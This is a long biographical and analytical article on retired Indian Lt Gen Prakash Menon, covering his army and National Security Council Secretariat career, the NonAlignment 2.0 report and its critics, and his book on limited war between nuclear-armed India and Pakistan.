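# Lt Gen Prakash Menon: Career, Books and Columns of an Indian Soldier and Strategist

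## Career from the Indian Army to Takshashila

Prakash Menon is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army who writes on strategy, nuclear weapons and relations between India's soldiers and politicians. He commanded troops in Kashmir and ran the college where senior Indian officers and civil servants study national strategy. In 2011 he became the first Military Adviser in the National Security Council Secretariat (NSCS), which supports the council and works under the National Security Adviser. He later became director of strategic studies at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru. He wrote *The Strategy Trap* (2018), co-wrote two other books, and is a columnist for the news site ThePrint.

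Menon's background is unusual among Indian strategic writers. He spent much of his service fighting an insurgency, earned a doctorate on nuclear deterrence along the way, and then worked for several years in the office that links the armed forces with the prime minister's national security staff. He complains that Indian politicians give their generals too little direction, and he has seen that relationship from both sides.

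### Army service

Menon joined the army in 1972 and served for nearly forty years. His earliest publicly recorded posting dates from 1989, when he led a company (roughly a hundred soldiers) on the Siachen Glacier. Indian and Pakistani troops had faced each other there since 1984, many of them at heights above 5,000 metres. According to *Lt Gen Prakash Menon, PVSM, AVSM, VSM, PhD* (2011), an anonymous post on the blog Report My Signal, he won an award for his performance in active operations on the glacier. The blog is a weak source, but the post looks like a copy of a biography for a security conference that year. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore also lists Siachen among his postings, along with the Line of Control that divides Indian-held from Pakistani-held Kashmir.

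After the glacier, he commanded a battalion, then a brigade, then a division in the counter-insurgency campaign in Jammu and Kashmir. The National Defence College's official list, *Former Commandants*, identifies the brigade as an infantry brigade in North Kashmir and the division as a Counter Insurgency Force in South Kashmir. Such a force is a division-sized headquarters that the army set up to fight militants rather than to hold a front against Pakistan. *Lt General (Dr) Prakash Menon*, a Takshashila Institution staff profile, also mentions operations in Central Kashmir, which may be where he commanded the battalion.

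He also served as Major General, General Staff at Northern Command, the army headquarters responsible for operations in Jammu and Kashmir. In that post he ran the operations staff for the whole command, so he had experience of the campaign in planning as well as in the field. His published biographies don't include his regiment or the dates of any of these posts after Siachen.

He holds all three grades of India's medal for distinguished service, which is separate from its medals for gallantry. From highest to lowest, the grades are the Param Vishisht Seva Medal (PVSM), the Ati Vishisht Seva Medal (AVSM) and the Vishisht Seva Medal (VSM). He probably received the PVSM in January 2011. A defence press release of 31 December 2010 listed only the lower two, the blog biography of 30 January listed all three, and the government announces its main military honours around Republic Day, on 26 January.

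### The National Defence College and the education of officers

Menon was Secretary of the National Defence College in New Delhi from December 2004 to June 2005, and he returned as Commandant on 1 January 2009. The college marked its golden jubilee under him, and he handed over to Air Marshal P.K. Roy on 1 January 2011. His two-year term was longer than those of his two immediate predecessors, who served ten and fifteen months. He is the only commandant from 1959 to the end of the 2010s whose entry in the college's list records a doctorate. He earned it at Madras University with a thesis on limited war and nuclear deterrence between India and Pakistan, which he later drew on for *The Strategy Trap*.

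The Union Cabinet also appointed him to an expert group for the creation of an Indian National Defence University, an idea that dated from the reassessment after the Kargil war of 1999. The project moved slowly, and one of his later columns is titled "Theatre commands to defence university, why Indian security interests need a political push".

He had already criticised officers' education in an RSIS lecture, "Missing the Forest for the Trees", in October 2014, three months after leaving the Military Adviser's post. He argued that Indian military education mostly fails to prepare officers for the higher command of war. Officers learn tactics well, he said, but they learn much less about strategy, especially how military force serves a political purpose. A general who doesn't understand what the government wants from a war can therefore win battles without advancing its aims.

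Menon wanted political understanding taught throughout higher military education, despite what he called the military's "instinctive dislike of politics". He argued that better courses would solve only half of the problem, because politicians also have to learn what force can and cannot do. The two sides therefore have to talk continuously, so that politicians learn the limits of force and generals know the political purpose their plans must serve.

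An article in Business Standard makes a similar complaint and gives a more concrete cause. Cadets at the National Defence Academy earn a first degree from Jawaharlal Nehru University, and officers who pass through the Staff College at Wellington earn a master's degree from Madras University. Those who do well commanding a unit, and then a brigade, take further courses. Officers therefore receive plenty of formal education, but the military controls most of it, and the instructors are officers on short postings who teach tactics and operations. The article calls the result "training" rather than "education". This fits Menon's diagnosis and helps explain it, because instructors who will return to the troops in two years teach what they already know.

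Six years after the Singapore lecture, Menon (2020) extended the argument further down the ranks to commanding officers, the colonels who lead battalions. He was writing after militants in North Kashmir killed Colonel Ashutosh Sharma of 21 Rashtriya Rifles on 2 May 2020. Another commanding officer of the same battalion had died about a kilometre away nearly twenty years before. Menon explained why these officers matter almost entirely in terms of morale. He wrote that soldiers in combat fight for their unit more than for the nation, and that the commanding officer makes a unit worth fighting for, so a battalion's performance can rise or fall when the colonel changes.

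The services spend heavily on preparing future commanding officers, but most of the effort goes into the skills that put "fire power on target". Menon thought this "necessary but insufficient". Counter-insurgency has no front line, and soldiers work among civilians while the press watches. What a battalion does in one village can have diplomatic and political effects well beyond it. Menon wanted officers to study how local actions can have these wider effects before they took command, and he expected them to need that understanding more as they rose in rank.

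Teaching politics to colonels raises an obvious worry that it could draw them into politics. The Indian Army is proud of staying out of politics, and the experience of neighbouring countries gives it reason to be. Menon answered that commanding officers should understand politics without taking part in it. The distinction is fair, but it is harder to maintain in a classroom than in an article, because somebody has to choose which political judgments the officers discuss.

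Menon also warned against longer service for all ranks. The saving looked attractive at the time, but it would make commanding officers older when those in any branch might have to fight. He asked for promotion on merit and a pay upgrade for officers passed over for promotion. The defence ministry was opposing that upgrade in court, but Menon thought it should treat the matter as one of military effectiveness rather than salaries.

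Menon was a well-placed insider, having run the college at the top of the system, but his claim is still a judgment. The deaths of two colonels show that militants target commanding officers, not what those officers had learned. Testing the claim would require comparing syllabuses or looking at campaigns in which ignorance of the political aim led to bad military choices.

### Military Adviser, 2011–2014

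The government of Atal Bihari Vajpayee created India's National Security Council in November 1998, six months after the country's nuclear tests. The prime minister chairs the council, and senior ministers sit on it. Its secretariat, the NSCS, gathers assessments from ministries and intelligence agencies, prepares papers for the council, and reports to the National Security Adviser. The NSCS had no Military Adviser for its first dozen years.

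*Defence will have a say too in the NSCS* (2011), another post on Report My Signal, described the armed forces' "long wait" for a voice in the secretariat and predicted that Menon, who had a good rapport with the National Security Adviser, would end it. The post was gossip and only partly right, since it also named him as a future Deputy National Security Adviser, a job that appears in none of his later biographies. It reprinted the press release of 31 December 2010, which announced that he was about to take over the army's area headquarters in Chennai. It is unclear whether he did. According to the NDC's entry, he went straight from the college to the NSCS, but that leaves January to May 2011 unexplained.

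The Military Adviser gives the secretariat military advice and links the armed forces with the national security staff. When the government appointed Menon's successor in 2018, the Daily Excelsior's *Khandare is Advisor NSCS* described the duties as following military developments in neighbouring countries and advising on matters common to the army, navy and air force. The newspaper put the post at secretary level, the rank of the civil servant who heads a ministry. A brief covering all three services mattered more in 2011 than it would now, because India had no Chief of Defence Staff, the senior officer over the three services, until 2020. Two later Military Advisers, Anil Chauhan and N.S. Raja Subramani, went on to become Chief of Defence Staff, as The Week reported in June 2026.

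Menon's biographies disagree about how long he was Military Adviser. The Toda Peace Institute's *Prakash Menon* and a profile from ISB, the Indian School of Business, say he held the post from May 2011 to 2017, while RSIS gives May 2011 to July 2014. The shorter term is almost certainly right. RSIS published its dates in the autumn of 2014, soon after that term ended, when Menon was a visiting fellow at the school. The fellowship would have been hard to combine with a full-time government post in New Delhi. The Daily Excelsior also reported that he served from 2011 to 2014, and that the post then stood empty until October 2018. The two profiles that give the longer term share most of their wording, so they probably copy a single text and should count as one source.

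The longer date could simply come from merging two jobs in a short biography. Asia Centre Bangalore's *Lt General (Dr) Prakash Menon* (2024) lists Menon as Military Adviser first and then, from 2015 to 2017, as Officer on Special Duty in the same secretariat, an Indian title for an official with a particular task outside the normal posts. It is still a little odd that Narendra Modi's government, which came to office in May 2014, left the post of Military Adviser vacant for four years and, for about half of that time, had the former Military Adviser working in the secretariat under another title.

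A second confusion over dates arose in June 2026, when the government appointed Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai Military Adviser. Ghai had been the army's Director General of Military Operations during Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. News Arena India ran the headline *Lt Gen Ghai becomes first serving officer appointed MA to NSCS* (2026), while The Week made the narrower claim that he was the first serving three-star officer from the army. By the RSIS dates, both claims are wrong. Menon became Military Adviser in May 2011 and left the army only in October, so he held the post for about five months as a serving lieutenant general, a three-star rank.

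The reporters, or the officials who briefed them, may have counted from the formal terms of Menon's appointment, which are not public. Takshashila's profile places the adviser's job "after his retirement in 2011", and anyone who worked from a line like that would have thought of him as a retired officer throughout. He was retired for nearly three of his three years and two months in the post. Ghai's appointment still broke with recent practice. Vinod Khandare, the adviser from 2018, had already left the army, and so had Subramani, according to India Strategic's *Lt Gen NS Raja Subramani Appointed Military Adviser to National Security Council*.

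Little is known about what Menon did as Military Adviser or during his special-duty years. The government has published none of his advice from either period, and his biographies list the titles without linking them to any decision or paper. His public work while Military Adviser included co-writing *NonAlignment 2.0* (2012), a report on Indian foreign policy by a group of scholars and former officials. His years in the secretariat show that he knew how the system worked, but they are not evidence that the government ever adopted any of his views.

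This matters most for nuclear weapons. The Foreign Policy Association's *Shiv Shankar Menon set to be new NSA* describes the chain of command that the Indian government announced. Only a Political Council under the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An Executive Council, chaired by the National Security Adviser, gives it information and advice and carries out its orders. Prakash Menon worked for the National Security Adviser, but that did not in itself make him a member of the Executive Council, and the strategic analyst Bharat Karnad claims that Military Advisers have no part in nuclear decisions.

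The policy behind that machinery is the background to most of Menon's writing. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month. In January 2003 the Indian government published a short statement of doctrine with two main promises. Under the first, no first use, India will use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, except that it may also use them in response to a major biological or chemical attack. Under the second, massive retaliation, India will answer any nuclear attack, however small, with a very large nuclear strike. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker than India's, has made no pledge of no first use and keeps open the option of using nuclear weapons first to stop an Indian invasion. In April 2011, a few weeks before Menon took up his post, Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with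 a range of about 60 kilometres. It presented the missile as a tactical nuclear weapon, one of short range or low yield for use on or near a battlefield. If Pakistan fired one at an Indian tank column on Pakistani soil, India's doctrine would call for a very large nuclear strike in return, and Pakistan would still have weapons left to hit Indian cities.

### Universities and the Takshashila Institution

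Menon's first position after serving as Military Adviser was a visiting fellowship in 2014 at RSIS, part of Nanyang Technological University. After his second spell in the NSCS, he joined research institutions in Bengaluru. He is an adjunct professor at the National Institute of Advanced Studies and professor emeritus at the Trans-Disciplinary University. Asia Centre Bangalore also lists him as a member of the executive council of the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), a New Delhi think tank that the defence ministry funds.

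Menon's main affiliation is with the Takshashila Institution. The institution's *Gen Prakash Menon is Takshashila's first Director of Strategic Studies* announced that he would head a new programme of multidisciplinary policy research and postgraduate teaching. He also became a professorial fellow and a member of the institution's council. The announcement is undated, but it mentions his special-duty post, so it cannot be earlier than 2015. He probably started in or after 2017, when he left the government. Takshashila's website still listed him as director in September 2026.

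Menon's own interest within the programme is "the role of force in statecraft", a phrase that appears in several of his biographies. His Singapore lecture covers the same subject under another name. His research papers apply it to India's nuclear path since the Kargil war, the risk of accidental war among China, India and Pakistan, the roles of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police and the Indian Coast Guard, and the staffing of the Department of Military Affairs, a new body in the defence ministry. He extended his old demand for political direction to procurement in a June 2020 piece listed under IDSA's *Prakash Menon*, arguing that India's drive to make its own weapons should follow political guidance and the country's geopolitical position rather than the mood of the COVID-19 pandemic.

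Most people who know Menon's work probably know it from newspapers. By May 2024, Asia Centre Bangalore had listed 149 articles by him, including at least one duplicate. Their subjects include Chinese troops in Ladakh, the recruitment of short-service soldiers and the navy's dress code. He has co-written books less often. *NonAlignment 2.0* and the later *India's Path to Power* are both attempts at a strategy for the country as a whole.

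## NonAlignment 2.0 and the debate over it

Menon was still Commandant of the National Defence College in November 2010, when an eight-member group began the meetings that produced *NonAlignment 2.0*. The group deliberated for fourteen months, with administrative help from the college and from the Centre for Policy Research, a New Delhi think tank, and released its report in New Delhi on 28 February 2012. The members wanted to state the principles of an Indian foreign and security policy for the next decade, which no government had put into a single public document. The Hindu reported that the National Security Adviser, Shivshankar Menon, and two of his deputies joined some of the sessions. Shivshankar Menon, a diplomat and a different person from Prakash Menon, became Prakash Menon's boss in May 2011.

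The other seven authors came from universities, business, government and the press. Sunil Khilnani directed the India Institute at King's College London, Pratap Bhanu Mehta was president of the Centre for Policy Research, and Srinath Raghavan wrote on defence. Rajiv Kumar ran FICCI, a business federation. Nandan Nilekani, a technology entrepreneur, chaired the authority that issues India's identity numbers. Shyam Saran had been foreign secretary, and Siddharth Varadarajan edited The Hindu. Menon was the only career soldier. Rediff's *India should aim to be powerful and set new standards* (2012) correctly listed him as a former commandant of the college but left out his post at the time, Military Adviser.

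The eight signed the report jointly. In the preface they warned that not every member would agree with every line, but said that all of them "fully endorse the basic principles". Menon therefore shares responsibility for the general argument, but being the group's only general is not enough reason to attribute the chapter on military power to him.

### Strategic autonomy and growth at home

During the Cold War, nonalignment meant staying out of formal alliances with either superpower. India compromised on this when it was in danger. It sought American help against China in 1962 and turned to the Soviet Union for protection against Chinese intervention as war with Pakistan approached in 1971.

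By 2012 there were no longer two blocs for India to stay out of, and NonAlignment 2.0 used "nonalignment" to describe a different task. It argued that India would have to manage "complicated coalitions and opportunities", working with different countries on different matters while the balance among the great powers kept shifting. The aim was strategic autonomy, the freedom to decide foreign and security policy without being bound to an ally. The paper called for India to have as many options abroad as possible, so that no other state could make it "act against our better judgment and will".

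They valued this freedom mainly for what it would allow at home. India was growing quickly but was still poor, and Saran had called it a "premature power", one whose influence abroad had outpaced its people's welfare. The authors expected India's strength to come from sustained growth, social inclusion and a working democracy, and thought India had to use the favourable conditions quickly because they might not last.

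Ashley Tellis, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, gave the report its most thorough reading. In *Nonalignment Redux*, Tellis (2012) noticed, as most critics had not, that the report called an open world economy India's "primary strategic interest", whereas the first nonalignment went with economic self-reliance and central planning. He thought the authors flattered India on this point. They placed it on the better side of arguments about liberalisation, then admitted a few paragraphs later that its restrictions greatly exceeded those of the median G20 country.

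NonAlignment 2.0 advised India not to take sides in the rivalry between the United States and China. It said India should build ties with several major powers to give China reason to act with restraint, but none so close that Beijing would see a serious threat. According to the paper, India would probably have to face its main security problems alone.

### The chapter on hard power

The chapter on hard power, meaning military force, started from the fact that India, Pakistan and China all have nuclear weapons. NonAlignment 2.0 concluded that the region would no longer see large wars to capture territory. A deep Indian advance into Pakistan could bring nuclear retaliation. China's vital areas lie far from the Himalayan frontier, and the mountains rule out a quick advance. India had built its offensive power around an army designed to take and hold ground, and that army was losing much of its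 use. The paper still called for a capable army for frontier defence and internal security, but with more of the military effort at sea.

NonAlignment 2.0 proposed different responses to small and large Chinese attacks. If Chinese troops seized a small piece of land, Indian troops would occupy a Chinese forward post in return, a "strategy of quid pro quo" that would give India something to trade. The paper judged that India could not answer a major offensive in kind. It proposed that local people fight a guerrilla war behind the Chinese lines while the navy put pressure on China in the Indian Ocean. India would also have to build the roads and communications that much of the border lacked.

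The hope placed in sea power is the weakest part of the plan. Tellis wanted a stronger Indian navy for other reasons, such as reassuring small states and limiting China's freedom in the Indian Ocean, but doubted it could make up for a stalemate on land. Ships can do little to an army in the Himalayas, and he thought China's trade would be harder to threaten in a crisis than people often suppose. Bharat Karnad (2012) made the same point more rudely in *Roadmap for Second-rate Power Status for India*. He imagined China taking Tawang, a border district it claims, while the Indian navy sank a few merchant ships, and reckoned Beijing would happily accept the exchange. The two men agree on little else about Indian strategy, which gives their shared doubt more weight.

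On Pakistan, *NonAlignment 2.0* gave up the idea of capturing territory and instead proposed "negative levers" and "positive levers". According to Daily Pakistan, the negative ones included controlled force across the Line of Control, punitive strikes from a distance, diplomatic pressure and public criticism of Pakistan's conduct in Balochistan, its restive south-western province. The positive ones included trade, joint energy projects, easier visas and contact with the Pakistani army. Talks would continue even after terrorist attacks, though their pace would depend on Pakistan's behaviour. Tellis admired this part because he thought routine diplomacy could end India's swings between grand peace initiatives and angry silence. Keeping a punitive attack limited is a harder problem, which Menon discussed at length in *The Strategy Trap*.

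Narendra Modi's government later used several of the negative levers. Daily Pakistan cited the government's raids across the Line of Control, its statements on Balochistan and its efforts to isolate Pakistan, and found no matching movement on the positive side. Tellis had expected the report's ideas to enter policy under Manmohan Singh's Congress-led government or a successor of similar politics, but it was Congress's main rival that used punitive measures like those it proposed. The similarity does not prove influence, since any Indian government seeking options between inaction and invasion would probably arrive at a similar list.

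NonAlignment 2.0 called for every nuclear state to disarm on equal terms, an old Indian aim. Until then, it recommended that India strengthen its own nuclear arsenal, especially the part based at sea. Submarines are hard to find, so their missiles are likely to survive an enemy's first strike, which matters to India because it has promised not to strike first.

Karnad wrongly complained that, apart from the fear of Pakistani escalation, the report did not mention "anything nuclear". It has a paragraph on nuclear proliferation, which Rajesh Rajagopalan discusses in a comment also titled *Nonalignment 2.0* (2012). Rajagopalan, a scholar of the realist school, which explains world politics mainly by power, objected that the authors asked India to oppose proliferation and in the next sentence mentioned the insecurity that drives states to seek the bomb. He thought that reasoning could excuse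 a nuclear weapon for anyone. Karnad's complaint was more justified about China, because he could find nothing nuclear in the report's plan for a war on that border.

### Partners and power

Tellis accepted most of NonAlignment 2.0's picture of the world but rejected its main advice, which he called "deeply misguided and potentially even dangerous". He based his argument on relative gains. India both trades and competes with China, and trade can make both countries richer while leaving China further ahead. A weaker country in that position, he argued, has to gain more than its rival, and can do so by tying itself more closely to a few friends. He wanted India to form preferential partnerships, above all with the United States, built on trade, defence cooperation and diplomatic support. He argued that neither India's democratic example nor its own military build-up would protect it.

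Brajesh Mishra, Atal Bihari Vajpayee's former National Security Adviser, had already made a similar case at the launch. He said that China wanted to be number one and that India's priority should be a closer partnership with Washington.

The best defence of NonAlignment 2.0 is that a close partnership could provoke China, India's stronger neighbour, without gaining India a defender. A partner may help India with weapons and technology but not fight for it in the Himalayas, and China may respond to the partnership by pressing harder on the border. The dispute therefore depends on how China would react, which neither side could show in 2012. Tellis has a clear advantage in that he said what India should do, whereas NonAlignment 2.0 advised a posture towards China that was "carefully nuanced and constantly calibrated", which is as hard to follow as it is to dispute.

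Rajagopalan thought the report went wrong from its second paragraph, which says that the main source of India's power will be "the power of its example". In his view, other states respond to material power, and moral standing follows from it. As evidence, he wrote that other countries courted India in the 1950s because they expected it to become a great power, lost interest after China defeated it in 1962, and returned when its economy grew. He also doubted that good ideas become international norms on their merits. Free trade and nuclear non-proliferation prevailed, he wrote, because strong states backed them.

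This is a good argument against moralising, but it damages the report less than it appears to. The example the report refers to is rapid growth together with democracy, and growth is material power. NonAlignment 2.0 also says that idealism without power "can be self-defeating". Rajagopalan's history even supports putting the economy first, as the report does.

His case on alliances was stronger. He said NonAlignment 2.0 was arguing against a military alliance that nobody in Delhi or Washington was proposing. The real choice, he argued, was close cooperation without a mutual defence treaty, like India's ties with the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s or China's with Pakistan. NonAlignment 2.0 had a partial answer, since it warned against any relationship that crossed a "threat threshold" in Chinese eyes, and an informal partnership could do that too. But it did not explain where the threshold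 lay, so an Indian official could not tell which partnerships would be dangerous.

### Karnad and the charge of settling for less

Karnad worked at the Centre for Policy Research, the think tank that had supported the project. He welcomed the shift of military attention from Pakistan to China, which he said he had been urging for years, but almost everything else annoyed him. He thought the authors were asking India to accept Chinese superiority on the border and avoid partnerships that might upset Beijing, which in his view did not amount to a strategy. If India followed their advice, he wrote, it would remain "a second-rate power".

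He compared the plan to seize posts in return with India's forward policy before the 1962 war, when India placed small, weakly supported posts in disputed areas and then lost badly. He wanted nine to thirteen mountain divisions able to attack into Tibet, rather than the four India had raised or was raising for that purpose. He also wanted nuclear demolition charges in the passes to bury an invading Chinese force on Indian soil. He dismissed the fear of Pakistani escalation, arguing that Pakistan would destroy two Indian cities at most and be wiped out in return.

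NonAlignment 2.0 offers an answer in its forecast that the gap between China and India was likely to widen. If that is right, India would probably lose a race to build offensive divisions, and the race would take money from the growth on which everything else depends. The comparison with 1962 is also a little unfair, because the paper proposed that India take a post after China had taken one, and build the roads to support it. Karnad's confidence about Pakistan is more worrying. A government can start a nuclear war that it has every reason to avoid, and if Karnad is wrong, two cities could be lost.

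His contempt for the guerrilla plan is easier to share. Vikas Kumar, an economist at Azim Premji University, called it "a solution from another age". Indian citizens living under Chinese occupation would have to carry it out.

### A serving adviser among the authors

*NonAlignment 2.0* was presented as its authors' own work and not the government's. Satish Chandra, a retired ambassador, called its independence "open to question" in *Why Non-alignment 2.0 does us a Disservice*, published in June 2012. Prakash Menon was the serving Military Adviser, and Saran headed a government-funded think tank. The National Security Adviser had taken part in some of the discussions, and a government college had helped to run them.

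Tellis cited the involvement of Shivshankar Menon and his deputies as a reason to take the report seriously, because it suggested that senior officials at least tolerated its approach. He also reported a more partisan suspicion from the columnist Swapan Dasgupta, who described the report as a foreign policy primer for the Congress party's heir apparent.

Chandra was right about Prakash Menon. Menon joined the project as head of a college and finished it as a senior official working under the National Security Adviser. He is unlikely to have signed a report that his boss strongly opposed. Readers who saw him described only as a former commandant could not have known about his current post, and the simplest remedy would have been to print it.

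Even so, the report is probably best described as close to the government in personnel but independent in content. Shivshankar Menon praised its overall thrust at the launch, but two of his predecessors criticised it there, Mishra on China and M.K. Narayanan on internal security. Some passages are also awkward for the government. NonAlignment 2.0 warns that reform and growth will achieve little if political leaders are "indecisive, irresponsible or indifferent". Tellis thought this warning read almost like an indictment of Singh's government, though he was sure that nobody had meant it that way.

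Chandra also accused *NonAlignment 2.0* of "pusillanimity" for recommending that talks with Pakistan continue after another attack like the one on Mumbai in 2008, and for ruling out deep thrusts into Pakistan even though India had its own nuclear deterrent. The paper supported punitive strikes, but its authors doubted that India's nuclear weapons would reliably stop Pakistan from using its own once an Indian army was deep inside the country.

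### India's Path to Power

Nine years later, four of the eight, Khilnani, Raghavan, Saran and Prakash Menon, worked on another report, *India's Path to Power* (Aiyar, Khilnani and colleagues, 2021). The group began meeting in May 2020 and finished in September 2021. The newcomers were Yamini Aiyar, president of the Centre for Policy Research; Nitin Pai, co-founder of the Takshashila Institution; Ajit Ranade, chief economist of the Aditya Birla business group; and Shivshankar Menon, who had left government and now signed as an author. The report listed both Menons under their former titles, this time accurately, so Chandra's old objection no longer applied. Takshashila hosted the report with a note that it did not represent the institution's views, although Pai, Ranade and Prakash Menon all held positions there.

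The group kept much of the earlier method. In the preface to *India's Path to Power*, it again warned that members would not agree with every line but said that all endorsed the basic principles. It still hoped for a national consensus on strategy and treated India's condition at home as part of its position abroad.

In 2012, NonAlignment 2.0 had expected India's model of development to sustain its rise. The new report was much less confident. In The Indian Panorama's *A strategy for India in a world that is adrift*, Shivshankar Menon quoted its judgment that "we can no longer take the success of our development model for granted". South Asia Monitor's *India's domestic politics must not become a constraint on its Neighbourhood First* (2021) drew attention to the report's warning that China and Pakistan might act together. The report called for a "politically guided" military response, with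 central planning and decentralised execution. Prakash Menon had been asking for political guidance of that kind for years, though eight people signed the report.

The title no longer included the word "nonalignment", and the group was somewhat less cautious about partners. Business Standard's *India's intellectuals lay down strategy for the decade ahead* reported that the group advised stronger partnerships with the United States, Japan and Europe, because they shared India's security concerns and supplied capital, trade and technology. Russia would remain relevant. This was closer to what Tellis had recommended in 2012, although the list was still broader than the small number of preferred friends he had in mind.

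## The Strategy Trap: limited war between nuclear powers

*The Strategy Trap* (2018) grew out of Menon's doctoral thesis. Soon after the 1998 nuclear tests, when he was an instructor at the Staff College in Wellington, a senior general told the teaching staff that the bomb would change nothing for the armed forces. Menon said it would change a great deal. Nobody else in the discussion agreed, and the commandant eventually told him to be quiet. Menon recounted the exchange in *India in the Nuclear Age*, an episode of the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, and said it led him to research the question.

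Menon took two years of study leave in Bengaluru, registered at the University of Madras, and worked on a related, still classified project funded by the Department of Atomic Energy. He also visited think tanks in the United States, but people there thought about nuclear weapons mainly in terms of the Cold War, and he decided that India and Pakistan needed a different treatment. When the leave ended, he had many notes but no thesis. He took command of the Haji Pir Brigade in North Kashmir while his professor found ways to extend the deadline. He finally finished the thesis, whose title Asia Centre Bangalore gives as "Limited War and Nuclear Deterrence in the Indo-Pak context", by getting up early to write while he commanded a counter-insurgency force in South Kashmir.

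The idea faced its first test while Menon was with the brigade. In December 2001 militants attacked the Indian parliament, and India mobilised its army against Pakistan in Operation Parakram. Menon was helping to prepare for a large war that he privately believed could no longer happen. The army eventually demobilised without fighting, and Menon concluded that his thesis still held. This is fairly thin evidence, since a government can decide against war for many reasons. In a review also titled *The Strategy Trap*, Subramaniam (2019) noted that Pakistan saw the outcome as a success for its nuclear threats, while Indians wondered whether they had shown restraint or had been unprepared.

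### From the 1998 tests to limited war

Menon starts from two ideas of what armed forces are for. In the 1940s the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the purpose of nuclear weapons was to prevent war, but armies still plan and train for decisive victory. Menon thinks every nuclear power has had to live with both ideas at once, and the general at Wellington was a fair sign that India had not yet noticed the conflict between them.

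The Kargil war made limited war between nuclear powers a practical question. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control, and India drove them off without crossing the line. The war stayed small even though both countries had nuclear weapons. The Indian government concluded that it could still fight Pakistan if it limited the war in space, time and objectives. Others thought India could go much further because Pakistan's nuclear threats were a bluff, which is roughly Karnad's position. Menon is closest to those who thought conventional war was no longer practical because it might cross the nuclear threshold. He acknowledges in the book that this is also Pakistan's official view, which is unlikely to have made it popular in the Indian Army.

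The Indian army planned for limited war under its Cold Start doctrine, which called for quick, shallow attacks into Pakistan before Pakistan or foreign governments could react. The political purpose of such a war was to make Pakistan give up its proxy war in Jammu and Kashmir, where it supported militants.

Menon judges that purpose by the standard of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who held that war is a continuation of politics. On this view, a war is worth fighting only if it changes what the opponent does. At Kargil, India wanted some mountains back, and soldiers could take them. Ending the proxy war is much harder, because Pakistan's generals would have to change their policy and not reverse it once Indian troops had left. In *The Strategy Trap*, Menon asks whether force could achieve this or would bring only "a temporary change of status quo".

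He has good reason to doubt it. He describes the Pakistani military as having a "stranglehold" on strategic decisions even under civilian governments, and the proxy war suits that military. It lets Pakistan tie down a stronger India, while nuclear weapons discourage India from hitting back. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons make a major war less likely and so make smaller-scale violence safer. A limited war would have to hurt Pakistan's army enough to make it give up the proxy war, one of its main instruments against India, but not so much that it feared for the country's survival.

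### Friction, fog and the trap

Clausewitz used "friction" for the many small things that go wrong in war and "fog" for how little commanders know about what is happening. Menon argues that friction and fog could turn a war that two nuclear powers want to keep small into one that neither can stop.

Menon (2019), in *India's Nuclear Journey Post Kargil*, described how a nuclear first strike could happen without anyone planning it. Intelligence agencies can observe an enemy moving missiles but cannot be sure what the enemy intends. Many aircraft and missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so an ordinary precaution can look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The leaders interpreting these movements will probably be in underground shelters, listening to contradictory reports. A misreading or an accident could then lead to a first strike. Menon concluded that governments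 must avoid reaching the point where they put nuclear weapons on alert.

The two countries' nuclear threats add to the danger. Tanvi Kulkarni, who reviewed the book for The Wire in 2019, reports that Menon calls Pakistan's threat to use battlefield nuclear weapons early and India's threat of massive retaliation "competing bluffs". Neither government could sensibly want to carry out its threat, but if each acts on the belief that the other is bluffing, one of them may carry it out anyway.

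Limited war therefore requires commanders to win a conventional war while avoiding a nuclear one, and these aims conflict. A general who is losing will want to strike deeper or hit the enemy's airfields, which may make military sense. That is why Menon says limited war is about "the primacy of military realities over political objectives".

The trap is that a war small enough to be safe will probably not make Pakistan end its support for militants, and a war large enough to do so could turn nuclear. Doing nothing also has a drawback. Chengappa (2018), in *The Strategy Trap*, another review that shares the book's title, quotes Menon's statement that India's military inaction had strengthened Pakistan's belief in the power of its nuclear threats. So India keeps preparing for a kind of war that is unlikely to achieve its aims, and Menon expects the two countries to keep clashing.

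### What Menon recommends

Menon thinks force should "make the use of force unattractive to political leaderships on both sides". If India retaliates, he wants it to destroy targets with firepower instead of capturing territory to bargain with, much as *NonAlignment 2.0* had proposed. He wants political leaders to include steps towards de-escalation in any plan for limited war, and military planners to fit their operations to stated political aims. He also asks for better officer education, better strategic communication and a no-war pact between India and Pakistan.

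The move to firepower partly makes sense, because an Indian tank column advancing into Pakistan is the thing most likely to provoke a nuclear response, and a destroyed target needs no garrison. But long-range strikes depend on aircraft and missiles that Menon thinks an enemy could mistake for nuclear-armed ones, so his remedy reduces the danger from a ground advance while increasing the danger of such a mistake. It is also slightly odd that he recommends a better way to retaliate when he expects retaliation to achieve little. The most charitable reading is that he thinks Indian governments will retaliate whatever he says, and he wants them to do it in the least dangerous way.

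The no-war pact is less convincing because it would require India to trust Pakistan to restrain militants whom Pakistan denies supporting. If India had that trust, the two countries would hardly need the pact.

### The reviews

Subramaniam, a retired air vice marshal, read the book as saying that India has adequate space below the nuclear threshold to fight a limited war. On the podcast Menon said something close to the opposite. Kulkarni reads Menon as conceding that the space exists but doubting that India can achieve much in it, which resolves most of the conflict. Menon probably caused some of the confusion himself, because he moves between two different claims, that India cannot safely fight a limited war and that it would gain little from one.

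Subramaniam liked the book but thought it too cautious, which he attributed to Menon's years close to national security decisions. He complained that Menon kept to the "party line" on India's long hesitation before 1998, and avoided the debates over dropping no first use and over aiming at Pakistan's nuclear forces. He thought Menon was at his best near the end, where he criticises politicians for being unclear about what force is for, and the armed forces for failing to persuade politicians that the military could coerce Pakistan. The second criticism is strange, because Menon himself doubts that force can coerce Pakistan at all.

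Chengappa, of Christ University in Bengaluru, called the book brilliant and mostly wanted more history in it. He mentioned a former army chief's story that a Chinese officer had threatened to use a tactical nuclear weapon during a border crisis in 1987–88. His most useful objection is that Menon left out the 1969 clashes between China and the Soviet Union on the Ussuri River, when both had nuclear weapons. Menon agreed on the podcast that nuclear strategy is nearly all theory because nuclear powers have so rarely fought each other, so omitting one of the few cases matters. Including it would not have settled the argument, though, because the fighting stayed limited but Chengappa thinks it came close to starting a world war.

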